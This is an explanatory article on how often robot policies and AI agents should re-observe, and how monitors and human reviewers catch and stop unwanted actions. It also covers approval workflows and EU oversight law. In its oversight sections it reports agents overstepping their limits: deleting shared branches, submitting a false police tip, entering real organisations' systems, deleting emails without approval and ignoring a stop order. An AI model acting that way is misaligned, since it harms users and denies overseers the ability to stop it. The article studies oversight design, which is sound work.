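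The real-robot test compared the network with executing all 50 actions and, for the mug, with AAC, which succeeded 48 per cent of the time. It did not include a shorter fixed horizon, which might have achieved part of the gain, although in simulation fixed horizons of 20, 30 and 40 helped little if at all. The network also had an advantage over AAC and AutoHorizon because, unlike them, it was trained on successes and failures at the tasks. A developer who can do such training could instead improve the actions themselves. On a simulated mug-hanging task, retraining LingBot-VLA's action generator at a fixed horizon raised success from 41 to 79 per cent, while training the small network raised it to 87 per cent.

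### Uncertainty doesn't show whether a look will help

Li and colleagues tested AAC on moving objects. A robot arm had to pick a red cube out of three on a conveyor belt and put it in a bowl. The belt was either stationary or moving at 2.5 or 5 centimetres per second. The policy was again π₀.₅, and each setting had 45 trials. AAC never beat the best fixed horizon, and it failed on the stationary and fast belts.

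They give two reasons. One is that entropy doesn't measure how useful a new observation would be. By the earlier formula for the value of looking, an observation is useful only if what the agent sees could change what it does. If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, its sampled plans will differ and entropy will be high, yet a new image of the obstacle won't make either route better. Conversely, entropy can be low when the robot needs to look, because all 20 chunks may grasp a cube the same way while the belt is carrying it away.

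The other reason is delay. AAC predicts 20 chunks instead of one, and the time from sending an observation to receiving the first action rose from about 0.14 to 0.29 seconds. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes, so an entropy rule that took no extra time might have done better. In Xu and colleagues' Libero tests, where objects stay put until the robot moves them, AAC raised π₀.₅'s success from 97.0 to 97.9 per cent. When the researchers placed objects in unfamiliar positions, it raised success from 30.9 to 34.8 per cent.

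The conveyor-belt results with fixed horizons show even more directly that looking again doesn't always lead to a new action. After 1,000 steps of training, the policy did best when it executed five actions at a time, and after 5,000 steps it did best with 15. The more heavily trained policy had learned to start each chunk with very small movements. The scene had barely changed after five actions, so if the policy replanned then, it predicted the same slow start again and never got past it. *VLA Knows Its Limits* reports a similar failure with a different robot. On a scale that gave credit for partial progress, the robot scored zero on putting a cube on a plate at a horizon of five and 81.5 per cent at a horizon of 10.

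A developer can look for this problem in recordings by having the policy predict a new chunk at each moment and measuring how much it differs from the unexecuted part of the old one. Two chunks predicted from the same observation will also differ a little, so that difference is the baseline. If a new observation changes the plan by no more than the baseline, replanning probably wouldn't have helped.

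A rule that sets the horizon in advance cannot respond to an object that moves unexpectedly during the chunk. Huang and colleagues mention two event-triggered alternatives. VLA-Corrector uses a learned model to predict how the scene should change and interrupts the robot if the real scene keeps drifting from the prediction. React When You Need To starts computing a new chunk when the scene changes. Both monitor the scene with less computation than running the full policy, as a threshold rule requires.

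### Compute the next chunk while moving

Li and colleagues found that what the robot did while the policy was computing mattered more. In synchronous execution, the robot finishes its current chunk of actions, sends an observation and stands still until the next chunk arrives. In asynchronous execution, the robot continues with the current chunk while the policy computes the next one.

With a horizon of 10 actions, synchronous policies succeeded in only 20 per cent of trials on the moving belts, while asynchronous methods succeeded in 60 to 75 per cent. Each method had 20 trials, so the figures are rough, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. One synchronous policy also received information about how objects had been moving, but this helped only when the researchers ran the policy asynchronously. It then succeeded in 60 to 70 per cent of trials at every horizon they tested.

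Waiting does the most harm at short horizons. The robot took 20 actions per second, and the policy needed about 0.145 seconds to return a chunk. A synchronous robot that executes 15 actions moves for 0.75 seconds and then waits, so it stands still 16 per cent of the time. If it executes only five, it moves for 0.25 seconds and stands still 37 per cent of the time. During each wait, the fast belt carries the cube another 7 millimetres.

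An asynchronous robot, by contrast, keeps acting while it computes the next chunk. If the computation takes *d* steps, the first *d* actions of the chunk are out of date when it arrives, and the robot has to skip them. It then executes the next *s* actions using an observation that is between *d* and *d* + *s* − 1 steps old. The robot can't replan more often than every *d* steps unless it has enough computing power to work on several chunks at once.

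The new chunk may also start some distance from where the old one has taken the hand, so the robot has to jump. Two of the methods Li and colleagues tested deal with this. Real-Time Chunking (RTC) steers the start of the new chunk towards the overlapping part of the old one. ABPolicy predicts smooth curves and adjusts each new curve to fit the movement the robot has just made. A third method, FASTER, focuses on delivering the first actions sooner.

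ABPolicy did best. RTC and FASTER succeeded about equally often, although in a separate test FASTER delivered its first action in about 0.1 seconds and RTC in 0.33. A smooth join therefore seems to help at least as much as acting a fifth of a second sooner. This comparison covers only a few methods on one robot, and the methods differ in more than smoothness and delay.

Executing the actions faster also helped. On the fast belt, raising the rate from 20 to 30 actions per second increased ABPolicy's success from 13 to 93 per cent and FASTER's from 0 to 33 per cent, with 15 trials each. Li and colleagues point out that the robot finishes each chunk sooner, so it looks again sooner. The robot also moves 50 per cent faster, which must make a moving cube easier to catch, so shorter gaps between observations may explain only part of the improvement.

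### Match the trigger to the situation

The right trigger depends mainly on what can reveal an error cheaply, and how soon:

| Situation | Trigger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code can read the result exactly | Stop if a coded test fails | A form field should contain a given postcode |
| The result is predictable but hard to test in code | Stop if the result doesn't match a prediction | A household robot should now be holding a pear |
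| The action is a search | Look before the next ordinary action | The agent opens a drawer to see what is inside |
| A cheap sensor measures the deviation | Look when it passes a threshold | A hand drifts from its path |
| No sensor runs between looks, but the agent knows how fast things can change | Set the next look in advance | An arm approaches a shelf that can't move |
| Objects may move during a chunk | Use a short horizon, compute during motion and add a sensor if possible | A cube travels along a belt |
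| The next action is irreversible | Look before it every time | The agent is about to send a payment |

A developer can combine several of these methods. An agent filling in a form might test each field in code, check its prediction after it opens a new page, and always look before it presses Submit. The agent also needs a maximum interval between observations, because its triggers can miss errors. The developer can set that interval with the square-root rule, counting only the errors that the triggers are likely to miss.

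Without a relevant signal that takes little time or computation to obtain, the best fixed interval between observations is hard to beat. A fair test compares an adaptive rule with that interval, using the same trained policy on new trials and counting the time the rule takes to decide.

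## Keep points at which a monitor or a person can intervene

An agent can't discover that it has misunderstood its user by checking results against its own predictions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

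Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. It seems to be common. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon ran thousands of tests and found that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of them.

A monitor therefore needs its own review interval. In the square-root rule, *p* was the chance that an action fails. For a monitor, *p* is the chance that an action is unwanted, whether or not it works, and *c* is the resources a review takes. Even when there is good reason to expect an agent's next ten actions to work, the monitor may need to check the third.

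### Recording, reading and stopping

A monitor can limit the harm only if it has a record of what the agent is doing, reads it in time, and can stop the agent. Many systems keep a record, but no monitor reads it in time or can stop the agent.

On 18 July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the details. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but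 they didn't prohibit submitting forms. On a page about the murder, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. It left the contact fields empty and submitted the form.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in their website's records. The records listed it as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

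The practical harm was small, but the tip had been on record for more than two months before anyone recognised what it was. More frequent screenshots wouldn't have helped the model, because the form had gone through as planned. A pause for approval before Submit could have prevented this, and a prompt review of the log would have let Anthropic warn the police the same day.

Records become harder to read through as they grow. In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which models had entered real organisations' computer systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's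 *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. A person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to review them at one minute each.

A person can also notice a problem and still be unable to stop it. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. SmarterArticles reports that it started deleting emails without waiting. The instruction to wait was apparently lost when the software condensed her large inbox to fit the model's context. Yue told the agent to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was working on.

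A message is an unreliable way to stop an agent. The model receives it as another observation, so it can't read a message sent during a batch until the batch ends, and even then it may not obey. A stop control should instead act on the software that carries out the actions. That software can block the next action, cancel queued actions and list those already completed, so that someone can repair a half-finished batch.

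### How many actions follow a bad one

The monitor's exposure is the number of actions the agent performs after a bad one before stopping. To calculate it, suppose the agent performs *r* actions per second in batches of *k*, and the monitor reviews each finished batch while the agent performs the next. Let *d* be the number of seconds from the end of a batch until the monitor has read it and the agent has stopped.

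The bad action is equally likely to be anywhere in the batch. If it comes first, *k* − 1 actions follow it before the batch ends, and if it comes last, none do, so the average is (*k* − 1)/2. The agent performs another *rd* actions during the review. The exposure is therefore

(*k* − 1)/2 + *rd*

For an agent that performs two actions per second, this gives:

| Actions per batch | Review time (s) | Exposure (actions) |
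|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 |
| 10 | 30 | 64.5 |
| 60 | 30 | 89.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 6.5 |

With a 30-second review, cutting the batch from ten actions to one prevents only 4.5 of the 64.5 actions, while cutting the review to 5 seconds prevents 50.

The balance depends on the agent's speed. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning effort, performed about one action every six seconds. At that rate, an agent can take about five more actions during a 30-second review, roughly as many as a batch of ten allows. The coding agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds could have deleted another 14,000 in that time.

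The formula also holds only if the monitor keeps up. At two actions per second, a batch of ten takes 5 seconds, so a single reviewer who needs 30 seconds to check each batch falls further behind with every one. The reviewer would finish checking the first minute's batches about five minutes after that minute ended, and the agent would have performed about 610 more actions by then. The developer needs six reviewers, a faster automatic check, or an agent that waits for each review.

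Even with enough reviewers, the review time can matter more than anything a developer gains by choosing the best batch size. If a review costs *c*, the expected cost per action is

*c*/*k* + *pD*((*k* − 1)/2 + *rd*)

The term *rd* doesn't contain *k*, so the best batch size is still √(2*c*/(*pD*)), and changing the batch size doesn't reduce the loss from *rd*. If a review costs $1, one action in 1,000 is unwanted, and each action after an unwanted one sends a parcel that costs $5 to recover, the best batch has 20 actions. Per action, the reviews cost 5 cents, the expected loss from the rest of the batch is 4.75 cents, and the expected loss from actions taken during the 30-second review is 30 cents.

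Stopping the agent by default when nobody responds limits *d*. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has brought in monitoring tools designed to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and to pause the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, 30 minutes is about 280 actions. The 30 minutes start only when the tools detect something, and in the case of the police tip, detection took 72 days.

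### Reviewing a batch before it runs

A monitor that reviews each batch before the agent executes it prevents every unwanted action it catches. The agent waits *d* seconds for each batch of *k* actions, which adds *d*/*k* seconds per action. With a 30-second review and batches of ten, each action takes 3.5 seconds instead of 0.5.

*At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises a study Anthropic made of its own staff, in which about 80 per cent of the time in an interactive session with Claude was spent waiting for a person. The figure includes waits for answers to questions about the task, so it overstates the time spent waiting for approval alone.

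A longer batch spreads the wait for review over more actions, and it adds no exposure because nothing runs during the review. But it takes longer to read. If a reviewer needs 20 seconds to understand the situation and 1 second for each action, ten actions take 30 seconds to review and forty take 60. The wait per action falls from 3 seconds to 1.5, but it stays above 1 second however long the batch is.

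A reviewer who sees the entire batch can also notice actions that seem harmless separately but are risky together, such as reading a private file and then opening an outside web page. Anthropic applies this idea in the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, where an automatic check handles approvals. The check treats a chain of commands as one action. If the agent writes a script that assembles a command, the check evaluates the assembled command before letting the script run.

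However, the reviewer doesn't see the results between steps. If a script deletes every branch whose name begins with "old", the reviewer can't tell from the code whether it will delete three branches or three hundred. If a later step depends on what an earlier one finds, the reviewer has to approve the rule for choosing without seeing what it will choose. A developer can use a dry run to list the branches first, or limit the script to ten deletions per approval. The batch should end before the first step whose effects nobody can work out in advance.

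The check can work better with less information. Anthropic's original check saw the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This kept planted text away from the check and prevented the agent from persuading it to make a bad decision. Adding the omitted text also made the check worse at recognising overeager actions. But if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, a check without the results can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or invented it. Anthropic has since given the check a few specific facts, such as a project's current state before a command that could discard unsaved changes.

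### What people catch when they approve each action

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents, but often because they would prefer another approach, so neither figure measures how well users notice danger.

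Anthropic tested that with 1,053 paid testers. While each worked on a coding task, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured, and approving the command did nothing. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

Adding the testers to the automatic check would have made almost no difference. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6 per cent.

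Testers rejected only about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people guarding their own data may do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automatic check the default. Its evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

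People also find ways to avoid frequent approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off. Before adding another request, a developer should therefore consider that users may respond by approving everything in advance.

A developer can repeat the experiment by occasionally replacing a request with a fake dangerous one that has no effect if approved, and counting how many of the fakes the reviewers reject. This measures whether the review works, which an approval rate can't do.

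### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code, before auto mode existed, as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), while experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent.

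Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and watch for problems instead. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. People who had bad experiences may have left before their 750th session, so the remaining users could always have been more trusting. Users who approve each action also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one. Many interruptions have nothing to do with preventing harm. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17 per cent came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

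People were also less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's programming interface, they were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions in the simplest tasks and 67 per cent in the most complex. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so complex tasks may get less supervision per action even though they have more room for error.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking requires a model call, so an agent can't ask in the middle of a batch. Each action a developer adds to a batch therefore removes a chance for the agent to ask and a chance for someone to interrupt.

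A person who only watches an automated system can lose track of what it is doing. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from a set of rules. When the system failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do. The researchers attributed this poorer understanding mainly to the change from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one. People who kept some control over the decisions lost less awareness of the situation than those who left everything to the system.

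The effect matters for the exposure formula, even though an agent that writes software differs greatly from a 1990s navigation aid. A person who hasn't followed the last 200 actions may need several minutes to understand an alert, and those minutes are part of *d*. It is safer for the software to pause the agent first and let the person catch up afterwards. The alert should include the original request, the proposed action and what it would change.

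People may mostly follow the agent even when they make the decisions themselves. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have chosen it at most about half the time. A reviewer who approves an agent's plan may therefore have used less independent judgement than the approval suggests.

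### Each action, the plan or only the exceptions

A developer can ask a person to approve every action, a plan at the start, or only the actions that software considers risky:

| The person approves | What they can judge | What they may miss | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | The exact command, just before it runs | One dangerous command among many routine ones | Before every action |
| A plan | Whether the agent has understood the request | Problems that appear only during the work | Once, at the start |
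| Only exceptions | A few risky actions, with time to examine them | Unwanted actions that the software allows | Rare, but the person has to catch up |

Approving a plan is the best of these for detecting a misunderstanding. If the agent says it will delete branches on the shared server, the user can object before it has done anything. But the plan has to be specific, because a user who reads only "clean up branches" can't know that the agent will delete them or on which server. The approval also doesn't cover actions that depart from the plan, so software has to compare the agent's actions with the plan as it works.

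If a person reviews only the actions that an automatic check blocks, each request is much more likely to concern a real problem. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, its automatic check blocked 83 per cent of real overeager actions and 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. If an agent took 100,000 actions and 100 were unwanted, a check with those rates would block 83 of the unwanted actions and about 400 harmless ones. The person would review about 480 actions instead of 100,000, and about one in six would be unwanted instead of one in 1,000.

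The other 17 unwanted actions would go ahead. The true number could easily be 10 or 25, because the test contained only 52 overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project's code) doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history. The user has to state what the agent may do, or the software has to ask, because better detection of dangerous commands wouldn't correct this kind of error.

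Software can resolve many exceptions without a person. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, uses an automatic reviewer that blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks and explains each block to the agent. The agent can then narrow the action or choose another tool, and the user is interrupted in only about 7 per cent of chats. Claude Code stops the agent and brings in a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and ends the session if no person is available. The limit matters because an agent that is blocked repeatedly may be pursuing the wrong goal, even if each block is correct.

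A developer can combine these methods. A person approves the plan, software checks every action against it, and the agent pauses for a person before any action that is irreversible or that the check can't settle. These pauses don't have to be frequent. Anthropic estimated in its study of agent autonomy that only 0.8 per cent of actions through its programming interface appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions. A company whose agent sends payments or messages all day would have many more irreversible actions.

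Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. The people who caught so little in the experiment were answering a stream of routine requests. The experiment didn't test slower reviews, such as an engineer taking ten minutes over a single deletion and looking up what depends on it. Developers have to keep the number of requests small to give people time for that kind of review.

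### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. An agent that updates delivery addresses would usually not count as high-risk, but the same agent could if an employer used it to rank job applicants.

Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to log events automatically. Article 26 requires the organisations that use it to keep the logs for at least six months and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 14, the design must let those people understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

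The Act doesn't limit how many actions or seconds may pass before somebody checks the system. It requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so the developer has to work out the interval. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on an identification until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

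The original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, so developers need to check which date applies to their system.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand that a human review it. This review can come after the decision, too late to prevent the initial harm. The United States has no general federal law that requires a person to be able to stop an AI agent.

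For robots, the EU's machinery rules are more specific and require most machines to have an emergency stop. Machines are exempt if an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not stop the machine any sooner than the normal controls do.
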